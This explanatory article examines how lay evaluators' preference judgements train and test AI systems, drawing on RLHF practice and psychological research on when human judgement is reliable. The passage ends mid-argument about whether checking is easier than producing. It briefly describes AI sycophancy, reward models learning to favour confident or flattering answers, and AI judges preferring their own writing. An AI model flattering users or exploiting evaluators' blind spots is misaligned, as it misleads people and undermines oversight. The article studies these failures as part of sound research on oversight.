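# Which tasks lay evaluators can reliably supervise and which they cannot

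## What do lay evaluators do when an AI system is trained or tested?

A lay evaluator is a person who judges the output of an AI system without professional training in the subject of that output. Some are paid crowdworkers who compare answers, and others are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button under a reply. The companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these judgements to train a system towards the answers people prefer and to test whether a new version improves on the last. Both uses assume that the person can tell the better answer from the worse one. That assumption is often safe. Most readers can tell which of two party invitations sounds friendlier, but few can tell whether a summary of a tax ruling has left out an important clause. Psychologists have studied for decades what distinguishes the tasks people judge well from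 those they judge badly, and their findings can help predict where lay feedback will reward the wrong behaviour in an AI system.

### From one choice to a trained system

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of writing to predict what comes next. At this stage, the model can continue a sentence but doesn't reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Meta model that was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, a gambling act and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers first show it many examples of questions with good answers. The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs evaluators. RLHF is appealing because nobody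 can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but almost anyone can look at two answers and say which they like better.

Suppose a tenant asks an AI system whether they may stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the boiler. The system produces two answers. Answer A says yes in four crisp sentences. Answer B explains that the matter depends on local law, that withholding rent can lead to eviction, and that the tenant should give written notice first. An evaluator with no legal training reads both and marks a preference, perhaps on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert reports that some early projects used an eight-point scale but reduced each rating to A or B before training on it. The resulting preference label records only that an evaluator preferred one of two outputs, both of which may be wrong.

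Some projects ask evaluators for their reasons. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, evaluators justified each choice in writing, and the researchers used a language model to sort the justifications. About 90% mentioned helpfulness, correctness or something close to them, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned an answer's similarity to the user's prompt. The NVIDIA team took this as a sign that its instructions had kept evaluators focused on substance. That may be true, but a written justification includes only what the evaluator could put into words afterwards. Someone won over by an answer's confident tone might sincerely write that it was "more correct".

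Training requires scores for far more answers than people could ever read, so developers use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, to predict evaluators' judgements. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number. The standard formula linking those numbers to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

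$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of A and B. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 in 100 evaluators should choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

Training reverses this calculation. An algorithm starts from the known labels and adjusts the scores to fit them. For each pair, it computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the evaluator's choice. With a difference of 1 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator chose A and 1.31 if the evaluator chose B. Reducing the total penalty over thousands of pairs raises the scores of the kinds of answers evaluators tend to choose. If 73 in 100 evaluators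 choose the crisp, wrong answer about the rent, the best-fitting scores put that answer about 1 point ahead.

This procedure does not refer to tenancy law. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that the reward model approximates human preferences, while the true reward, which developers would like to maximise, stays unobserved. According to the same survey, pooling many evaluators does not yield a neutral "human preference" either, because the resulting score also depends on which comparisons the developers sampled and how they fitted the model.

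In the last step, the system generates several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers. Someone's choice about a boiler may therefore affect the system's later answers about deposits and subletting. One popular variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the system directly on the preference labels. It is simpler to run but depends just as much on the labels.

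### Who does the judging

Whether an evaluator is lay or expert depends on the subject. A software engineer hired to grade code is an expert evaluator, meaning a person who judges output in a field in which they are trained and practise. The same engineer is a lay evaluator when judging answers to the tenant's question, regardless of pay.

Developers have recently been hiring more people with expertise. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later NVIDIA dataset, three to five people judged each pair independently. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. In September 2025, xAI cut at least 500 people from the team that labelled data for its chatbot Grok, letting generalists go while hiring specialist tutors, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*.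 Mercor, a San Francisco firm described in Fortune (2026), recruits people from many professions to train AI models to do their kind of work.

AI models now do much of the rating that crowdworkers once did, partly because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the cost of a label from an AI judge at less than a cent. An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt to compare or grade outputs, often using a rubric, which is a checklist written for the particular question. Where a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a program that must pass its tests, developers can reward the system for being right without using human or AI ratings.

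Lay judgement is still used. Companies still buy human preference data and, according to Lambert, regard it as a real technical advantage, although outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI labels went into the latest models. Some pipelines send the hard cases to people and leave the rest to an AI judge. Language models also grade inconsistently and tend to favour their own writing, so developers compare an AI judge's verdicts with human verdicts to decide how far to trust it. If the humans were lay evaluators who mistakenly preferred the crisp answer about the rent, an AI judge that makes the same mistake will pass the comparison.

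Users also supply judgements, unpaid and in very large numbers. Their feedback includes ratings, thumbs up or down, and the replies they type when an answer disappoints them. ChatGPT has sometimes shown a user two answers and asked which is better, and visitors to the public site Arena compare answers from two anonymous models. Some companies train on this feedback, while others use it only to compare models. Unlike crowdworkers, users have usually written the question themselves, and a company relying on user feedback can't separate the two roles. Researchers have asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, because this may encourage sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

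### What would make a judgement right

We can judge how accurate lay evaluators are only if we know what they are supposed to be accurate about. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely settle this, and distinguishes three roles that an evaluator (usually called an "annotator") might play.

An evaluator may apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to look at. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, which much of the later work on RLHF followed, used evaluators largely in this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and one of their criteria for selecting evaluators was at least 75% agreement with the researchers. An evaluator in this role is accurate when their labels match what the designers would have said, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with.

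In the second role, the evaluator gives evidence about something the designers do not get to decide. This may be a fact, such as whether an answer states a drug dose correctly, and a judgement is then accurate if it fits the fact. It may also be what a community thinks, such as whether people find it offensive to quote a song's swear words. In that case, one person's answer is a bit like one response to a poll, and only the poll as a whole can be accurate or inaccurate. On Coyne's reading, Anthropic's early work on RLHF, also from 2022, comes closest to this role. Its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them for agreement.

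Coyne's third role for evaluators is authority. It applies when reasonable people keep disagreeing and no outside standard settles the question, or when it seems wrong for a company to settle it alone. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but whether the chatbot should address it is a separate question. A representative group of evaluators might act here as a small legislature, whose decision binds the designers because of who made it. It makes little sense to mark a member of that group wrong for voting with the minority, though one can object that the group was unrepresentative or that the votes were miscounted.

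A single comparison can mix all of these. The tenant's two answers differ in legal accuracy, which is a matter of fact, and in tone, which Coyne would mostly leave to the designers. InstructGPT's evaluators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a person reading those words could not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own view. The label does not show which standard the person applied. This matters when measuring evaluators, because a label that is wrong about tenancy law may still be an accurate record of which answer people enjoy reading.

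### Two ways of being wrong

When a question has a correct answer, researchers test evaluators against a gold label, a verdict they treat as correct because it comes from a better method than the judgement being tested. For code, that method may be running it. For the tenant's question, it may be having a housing lawyer look up the statute. Gold labels can be mistaken, and they suit some evaluator roles better than others. The designers' own verdict is the natural gold label for an evaluator who is extending their judgement, but a poor one for an evaluator who knows something the designers do not. Coyne advises against using gold labels at all where evaluators represent a community's preferences or exercise authority.

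Agreement with a gold label measures validity, which is whether an evaluator reaches the right verdict. Reliability is whether the same verdict is reached again, either by the same person judging twice or by a second person judging independently. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly reliable, but valid only to the extent that longer answers are better. Developers often report statistics on how far their evaluators agree with one another, which measure reliability and do not show that the evaluators were right.

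When developers pool many labels, random errors, such as those caused by tiredness or misreading, tend to cancel out, but errors that evaluators share do not, because they lean the same way. The preference formula can be used to compare the two. If 90% of careful, well-informed people would prefer Answer B, the correct one, a reward model fitted to their choices would place B about 2.2 points ahead. If carelessness flipped one label in five at random, B would still win 74% of comparisons and lead by about 1 point. If instead the evaluators were attentive but A's confident tone persuaded 60% of them to choose it, A would lead by about 0.4 points, and collecting ten times as many labels from similar people would only make the estimate of that wrong figure more precise.

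Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" while AI-generated data is the reverse, which implies that people's errors are mostly random. That may be fair as a comparison with AI judges, but it seems to understate the errors that human evaluators share. In the same book, Lambert warns buyers of human data that evaluators tend to favor long answers, certain kinds of formatting and answers that agree with them.

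Lay evaluators reliably supervise a task when their judgements are good enough that training on them moves the system towards the intended behaviour. Consistent judgements alone do not meet this standard. Evaluators can be much less accurate than a lawyer and still meet it if their mistakes are scattered. The pattern of their mistakes matters as well as the number. For example, evaluators might choose the better answer in 60% of pairs, but if nearly all their mistakes favour a confident tone, a reward model trained on their labels can learn to reward confidence as well as correctness.

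## Which features of a task let people judge it well

By the early 1990s, psychologists had reached conflicting conclusions about experts. Those who studied decisions kept finding that experienced professionals made the same errors as everyone else, while those who studied chess and physics kept finding that experts did far better than beginners on nearly every test. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both groups were right about the people they had tested. The decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the others had mostly studied people whose subject matter does not change, such as physicists.

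James Shanteau, a psychologist, reviewed the evidence on how well experts in different occupations make judgments. Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, test pilots and chess masters did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and court judges did badly, despite years of practice. Weather forecasters, whom other researchers tested, also did well. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite a 1977 study in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had put the chance of rain at 90%. Experience alone can hardly explain the split, since an admissions officer may read as many applications as a livestock judge sees cattle. In Shanteau's theory, competence depends on knowledge of the field, psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies and the characteristics of the task. He argued that researchers had paid too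 little attention to the last of these.

### Shanteau's ten contrasts

Comparing the tasks that experts did well with those they did badly, Shanteau arrived at ten differences.

| People tend to judge well when | They tend to judge badly when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the object holds still | it keeps changing | A soil sample stays the same during an inspection, while a share price moves. |
| they judge a thing | they judge behaviour | A grain inspector grades wheat, while a personnel selector predicts how an applicant will work. |
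| experts agree on what they are looking at | experts disagree | Two chess masters see the same position, while two psychiatrists may describe one patient differently. |
| the problem is fairly predictable | it is less predictable | Tomorrow's temperature is easier to foresee than a country's politics in ten years. |
| people expect some errors | people tolerate few errors | A forecaster can be wrong about Tuesday, while a doctor who misses a disease may face a lawsuit. |
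| cases repeat | each case is unique | Bridge players see thousands of similar deals, while every trial has its own facts. |
| feedback arrives | no feedback arrives | A forecaster soon knows whether it rained, while a life insurer may wait 20 years. |
| an objective analysis exists | only opinion exists | A laboratory can test soil, while psychiatry has few comparable tests. |
| the problem splits into parts | it does not split | An accountant can check accounts line by line, while a court judge must take a defendant's remorse as a whole. |
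| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare | Forecasters consult computer models, while an interviewer may have only notes. |

Two of these features matter especially for supervision. Outcome feedback is information the judge receives about whether an earlier judgement was right. Decomposability is the degree to which a judgement splits into smaller ones that people can make separately and then recombine.

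Fear of serious mistakes can make people's judgments worse, which makes the entry about errors the most surprising on Shanteau's list. *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* (Bolger, 1995) gives the example of doctors who practise "defensive medicine" because they fear litigation. They diagnose too much, because missing a disease has worse consequences for them than treating a patient unnecessarily. Habits like this can leave professionals more biased than people with no training. Bolger also describes an obstacle that Shanteau doesn't list. People judge poorly when information arrives too fast or in too great a quantity to process, as in online share dealing.

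### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that a person's intuitive judgement can be skilled only if the environment offers valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them. They had expected to disagree, since Klein had spent much of his career studying good intuition, such as that of fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent his documenting bad intuition.

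A valid cue is an observable property that correlates with what the judge wants to know. A judge can use one without being able to name it. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. When researchers went through particular incidents with them, the nurses identified a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

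Practice can't improve judgment where valid cues are missing. Picking shares is one example, because if public information could reveal how a share will do, traders would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting lacks valid cues too. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-term forecasts from highly educated, experienced experts, and after fifteen years they had proved no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task, which they call "simply impossible", rather than the experts.

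The "impossible" label fits forecasts about the distant future better than it fits political forecasts as a whole. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), which Tetlock co-wrote, describes four forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of people answered questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Each year the organisers put the most accurate 2% into teams, where these "superforecasters" became more accurate still. None of them was a subject expert, but they beat US intelligence analysts on the same questions by roughly 30%. Political questions with a fixed deadline evidently contain some valid cues.

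To learn to judge a task well, people need practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. The amount of practice needed varies widely. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate of 10,000 hours for a chess master, while a small child needs far less practice to tell dogs from cats. People also need to pay attention to the feedback. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands every working week, but *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reports that they estimated the frequency of certain hands no better than lay people did. The researchers who tested them suggested that dealers have no reason to keep track.

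Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein borrow an example from the decision researcher Robin Hogarth, who calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked". An early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted, and each case seemed to confirm his skill. Wright and colleagues retell a milder version in which a busy waiter gives worse service to diners he expects to tip badly, and they then do. Unlike a judge who gets no feedback, the physician and the waiter became more confident in a mistaken rule each time they applied it.

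### One profession, several levels of skill

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear in both of Shanteau's groups. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. An auditor may be good with "hard" data such as accounts receivable (money that customers owe a company) but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Larrick and Feiler make a similar division in finance. Analysts can estimate what a company's shares are worth today, because earnings and market conditions are informative cues. They cannot reliably predict how the price will change, so whether they are experts depends on the task.

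People have trouble telling whether their own judgment is reliable. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, partly because it depends on how well the evidence fits together and not on how good it is. Several weak reports that repeat one another can feel more convincing than one solid report. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that these assessments had almost no validity, but he still felt certain after learning this. An unskilled intuition may come from attribute substitution, in which a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one, but it feels the same to that person as a skilled intuition.

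The right training can make people's confidence a useful guide to whether they are correct. Larrick and Feiler say that people who are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time, while weather forecasters who were 90% sure were right 90% of the time. Forecasters state a probability and see what happens every day, but few people get this kind of practice.

### How predictability limits accuracy

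An older tool, the lens model, can be used to measure the limits set by a task. Egon Brunswik developed it from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. In the model, a person judges something they cannot observe directly by relying on cues, which act as a lens. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared their estimates with the patients' results on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

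A correlation of 0.47 could mean that the psychologists read the inkblot scores badly or that the scores say little about IQ. To separate the two explanations, researchers fit two formulas to the same cues, as *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) sets out. The outcome formula is the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the outcome, here the IQ score. The judge formula is the weighted sum that best predicts the judge's own estimates. The lens model equation then breaks accuracy down:

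$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the task, the correlation between the outcomes and what the outcome formula predicts. It does not depend on the judge.
- $R_s$ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and what the judge formula predicts. It falls when someone gives different answers to identical cases.
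- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the judge gives each cue roughly the importance it deserves.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge has noticed something real that neither formula includes.

A judge who weights the cues well ($G = 0.9$), is fairly consistent ($R_s = 0.8$) and notices nothing beyond the listed cues ($C = 0$) has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65, on a task with predictability of 0.9. On a task with predictability of 0.4, the same judge reaches only 0.29. Training the judge to use ideal weights with complete consistency would raise accuracy on the second task only to 0.40, still far below the 0.65 achieved on the first task without that training.

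The cap applies only to the accuracy a person can get by weighting the listed cues and adding them up. Paul Meehl, a psychologist who championed statistical prediction, gave the standard example of an exception. A formula that predicts someone's movements from their habits will fail on the day they break a leg, but anyone who sees the plaster cast will know to ignore the formula. If noticing such things gave our judge a $C$ of 0.3, their accuracy on the unpredictable task would be about 0.45, slightly above the task's predictability of 0.40.

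Inconsistency also lowers accuracy, and people can be surprisingly inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a judge formula for each clinician and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, even though they reflected only the clinicians' own habits. A formula is perfectly consistent, so its $R_s$ in the equation is 1. On the unpredictable task above, using one would raise accuracy from 0.29 to 0.36. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled studies of this kind and found the same advantage, which was larger when an objective standard defined the right answer.

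Accuracy varies considerably between fields. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* (2009) pooled 43 judgement tasks involving 1,032 people and found an average accuracy of 0.42. The average was 0.22 in psychology and 0.58 in a group of other professional fields. These figures cannot separate the effect of the field from the effect of the people in it.

Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, held the profession constant by studying only weather forecasters' predictions of temperature and precipitation. The forecasters were highly accurate, agreed closely with one another, and did about as well as a linear regression model. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters, and a task's predictability was an excellent guide to forecast accuracy. This is good evidence that the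 task matters, but the study may understate how much the person matters, because forecasters share training and computer guidance and so had less room to differ than a random group of people would.

### How well the list holds up

Shanteau looked for features that separate two groups of occupations after other researchers had measured how well each performed. With ten features and about twenty occupations, some of the patterns may be coincidences. The features also tend to occur together. Weather forecasting combines predictable problems, daily repetition, prompt feedback, objective measurements and computer models. Clinical psychology lacks most of these, so comparing the two fields can't show which feature explains the difference in performance. Some features may be results of good judgement rather than causes of it, since people can build a useful decision aid only for a problem they already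 understand fairly well.

Fergus Bolger and George Wright tried to explain expert performance with fewer features. Their 1994 review, as summarised by Wright and colleagues, found good performance in six studies and poor performance in nine. They attributed the difference to "learnability" (whether data, models and usable feedback allow people to improve) and "ecological validity" (whether the test asked for the kind of judgement the experts make at work, in a format they know). Performance was good where both were high. Fifteen studies are limited evidence for a theory, but ecological validity suggests a possible problem with Shanteau's list. Some professions may look incompetent because psychologists gave them unfamiliar tests.

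Different fields have also judged performance by different standards. Chess ratings are based on wins and losses. Researchers have often compared clinicians with a statistical formula and identified expert firefighters by asking their colleagues. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that an experienced clinician can beat a novice and still lose to a formula, so whether that clinician counts as an expert would depend on the comparison.

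There are also exceptions within the groups. Soil judges are on Shanteau's list of good performers, and laboratory tests could easily correct them. But Bolger cites a 1984 study, co-written by Shanteau, in which they relied on irrelevant materials in the soil. Bolger guesses that these materials matter in other analyses that soil judges often do. Insurance analysts are also on the good list, but when Wright and colleagues asked life insurance underwriters to directly estimate how often various causes of death occur, the underwriters did no better than students. They did better when comparing causes in pairs. Underwriters rarely learn how their decisions turned out, and their training rewards agreement with senior colleagues.

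Fields can move from being judged poorly to being judged well as they mature. Bolger cites a 1971 study that found weather forecasters as overconfident as untrained people. After forecasters in the United States began routinely stating numerical probabilities, their performance improved over the following years. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, trace low competence in a profession to outcomes that are hard to measure, poor feedback and a lack of accurate tools. A profession can work on all three. Medicine did so when it began to teach students from thousands of past studies. Before that, doctors had bled their patients for centuries and thought it helped.

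Experiments can separate features that occur together in real occupations, and they support some of the ten features much better than others. Predictability has the strongest support. In laboratory studies of "multiple-cue probability learning", experimenters invent the cues and decide how closely each one goes with the outcome, so they can vary predictability while holding the other features constant. Kaufmann and colleagues note that uncertainty in the task affects how consistently people judge. An unpredictable task therefore seems to harm judgment in two ways, by lowering both $R_e$ and $R_s$.

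Experiments also support the importance of feedback. Larrick and Feiler describe their own research on people who estimate demand for a product from past sales. If stock is left over, these people know exactly how much customers wanted, but if it runs out, they learn only that customers wanted more. People who saw such records underestimated demand, even when they were trained in stock management principles and paid for accuracy.

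Splitting a problem into parts can make it easier to judge, but the evidence that it improves people's judgments is mixed. Few people can work out in their heads the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards, but most can work out the chance for each draw (4 in 52, then 3 in 51) and multiply them with a calculator to get about 1 in 221. Estimates built up this way obey the laws of probability better than estimates made in one go. In a 1988 study by Wright and colleagues, however, forecasts assembled from parts were no better calibrated than whole ones, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, came no closer to happening 70% of the time. If people misjudge the parts, their errors carry over into the total even when the arithmetic is correct. These experiments concerned uncertain future events, and splitting may help more when people can look up the answer to each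 part.

Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. This is strong evidence for using the rule, but it does not show that people judge better when they consult a decision aid. The evidence for several other contrasts, including whether a task concerns things or behaviour, whether experts agree, and whether errors are tolerated, comes mainly from comparisons between occupations, so predictions that depend on these contrasts alone deserve less trust.

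### When training makes a difference

Most of this research concerns professionals, but it also has implications for people without training. Bolger and Wright argued that experts and novices will perform about equally on tasks that are not learnable, as Tetlock's experts and newspaper readers did. Clinical psychology seems similar. Bolger cites a review of more than fifty comparisons in which training improved accuracy but experience added almost nothing, so graduate students did as well as psychologists with years of practice.

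Experts may also have little advantage when a problem is clear enough for anyone to follow. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* argues that the gap between experts and novices should be widest for moderately structured problems and narrowest for highly structured and highly unstructured ones. In its experiment with a moderately ill-structured problem, experts chose fewer but more informative pieces of evidence than novices, weighed them more consistently and judged more accurately. A small gap between lay people and experts can therefore mean that both groups do a task well or that both do it badly.

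Lay people also have skills that they learned under nearly ideal conditions. Kahneman and Klein point out that anyone can hear tension or tiredness in a familiar voice on the phone. People practice this for years, with valid cues and a friend who will soon confirm or deny the guess. The same people can usually tell whether a reply sounds kind or rude, but they may never find out whether a paragraph about eviction law was correct.

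## What do those features predict about judging AI output?

Kahneman and Klein wrote about nurses, fire commanders and chess players, and Shanteau wrote about grain inspectors and court judges. None of them discussed chatbots, so applying their findings to a crowdworker who compares two answers about eviction is an extrapolation. The resulting predictions could be wrong even if the psychology is right, because judging AI output differs in several ways from the work they studied.

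The experts who developed skilled intuition had seen a great many similar cases. A lay evaluator may compare answers about a boiler, then Roman history, then a cake recipe, and seldom finds out which was right. Outside everyday subjects, lay evaluators therefore rarely meet the conditions for skilled intuition. Crowdworkers may hear how often they agreed with a company's own staff, but this only teaches them to agree with the staff, who may also be wrong.

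On the other hand, lay evaluators don't always have to rely on intuition. They can often open the source an AI system cites or redo a sum, whereas a stockbroker can't look up next year's share price. Research on intuition provides little evidence about how well people do these checks.

Unlike the soil that soil judges assess, AI output also changes in response to how people judge it, because developers train AI systems to produce more of what evaluators approve of. A cue that is valid when evaluators first rely on it can therefore become misleading later.

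### Three ways to reach a valid verdict

People with no training in a subject can still judge an answer well if they have learned from everyday life to recognise a good one, if they can check it, or if their own taste is the standard.

People can recognise more than they can produce. In the Remote Associates Test, they look for one word that goes with three others. Few people can quickly find the word for "dive", "light" and "rocket", but as Kahneman and Klein point out, everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. English speakers already know skydive, skylight and skyrocket, so they can judge the answer. By the same reasoning, someone who could never write a good wedding speech may be able to pick the better of two.

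An explanation can help people recognize a correct answer that they would not recognize on their own. Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns on the chessboard that other grandmasters missed, but the others could see that the patterns were valid once someone explained them. Those grandmasters knew enough chess to notice a bad explanation, but a tenant reading an argument about eviction law may not know enough law to do the same.

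Evaluators can use a check in place of intuition. The blog post *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) gives the examples of running a program, repeating a calculation on a calculator, clicking a link to see whether it is real, and putting a mathematical proof through a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step. Evaluators don't need to be able to write the program or the proof, but they do need to know what the check establishes. Clicking a link, for example, shows that a page exists, but the evaluator has to read the page to see whether it supports the claim.

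An evaluator's own reaction can settle questions of taste, but not whether an answer is correct. If a developer wants to know whether a reader enjoyed a story, the reader's reaction is the right answer. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of how people and language models judge pairs of answers, includes a case in which all seven human evaluators said that Answer A was warmer and Answer B more direct, but four preferred B overall and three preferred A. They apparently recognized the same qualities but valued them differently. This is only one case, and the dataset had cut A short, which may have put some readers off.

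### Checks that people skip

People often fail to carry out a check even when it is easy. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle that Shane Frederick studied. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat's price is $1 higher than the ball's. People have to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents, but almost everyone thinks of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. The check takes a few seconds, yet about 50% of students at universities such as MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

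In the word puzzle, only the right answer feels right, but in the bat-and-ball puzzle a wrong answer does, so nothing prompts people to check it. An AI system's mistakes may often feel right too, because language models learn from human writing to produce text that sounds plausible.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what happens when a chatbot supplies the tempting answer. They gave people seven puzzles like the bat and ball and let some of them consult a chatbot. They had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who could consult it got 71.0% right when it was told to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was told to give the wrong one.

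Participants opened the chat on about half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure may not apply to everyone, since the people who opened the chat may have been those who found the puzzle hardest. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned both the chatbot and its mistakes at random. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers (77% versus 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

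These participants were solving puzzles, whereas evaluators judge finished answers. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to an evaluator's job by asking 24 people, mostly professionals, whether AI-written answers to 15 critical-thinking questions were correct. Each answer gave step-by-step reasoning and then a conclusion. The researchers made seven of the answers wrong by changing only the conclusion, so a careful reader could have noticed that it did not match the reasoning.

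The researchers estimated that participants recognised correct answers as correct 71% to 81% of the time, depending on length, but caught the error in only 25% of short wrong answers, 54% of medium ones and 31% of long ones. Random guessing would have caught half. The differences between lengths are uncertain because there were so few participants, but overall they clearly tended to approve answers.

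Ordinary users seem to check AI output somewhat less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found that when the company's chatbot, Claude, produced a finished piece of work, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in other conversations, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context. The last two differences are small, and users may have done some checking outside the chat.

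### Answering an easier question

Evaluators who can't recognise quality, carry out a check or go by their own taste usually still give a verdict, because their job requires one. They are likely to judge something easier instead, which is called attribute substitution. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people pick one that is about as impressive as her early reading, though reading age is a poor guide to grades many years later. Similarly, an evaluator who can't tell whether legal advice is correct may judge whether it sounds like a good lawyer wrote it.

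For AI output, the most likely substitutes are length, fluency, confidence and agreement with the evaluator's own views. In ordinary life, all four are some evidence that an answer is correct. Someone who knows a subject can usually say more about it, and with less hesitation, than someone who is guessing. People also have reasons for many of their opinions, so an answer that contradicts those opinions may well be wrong. Language models weaken this evidence because they can produce a long, fluent and confident answer whether or not it is correct.

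People do not always rely on such substitutes. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of AI-written answers to scientific questions. The 102 evaluators, researchers who could open the cited sources, showed no clear preference for longer answers and slightly preferred answers with fewer citations. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when its lead in citations grew by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the pairs typically differed. Because the evaluators had both expertise and a way to check, the result can't show which of the two kept them from rewarding length. The analysis also did not test whether they chose the more accurate answers.

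Some substitutes may tempt people less than others. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), AI judges preferred the more flattering of two answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while human evaluators did so about half the time. But flattery is fairly easy to notice, whereas an evaluator may think an answer is right because it agrees with their own opinion.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Some AI researchers are more optimistic about evaluators because they think checking work is generally easier than doing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He pointed out that football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play professionally, and that shoppers can compare phones they could not build. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives similar examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku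 takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check, and any lay person can quickly see whether a website like Instagram is working, although engineers may need years to build it.

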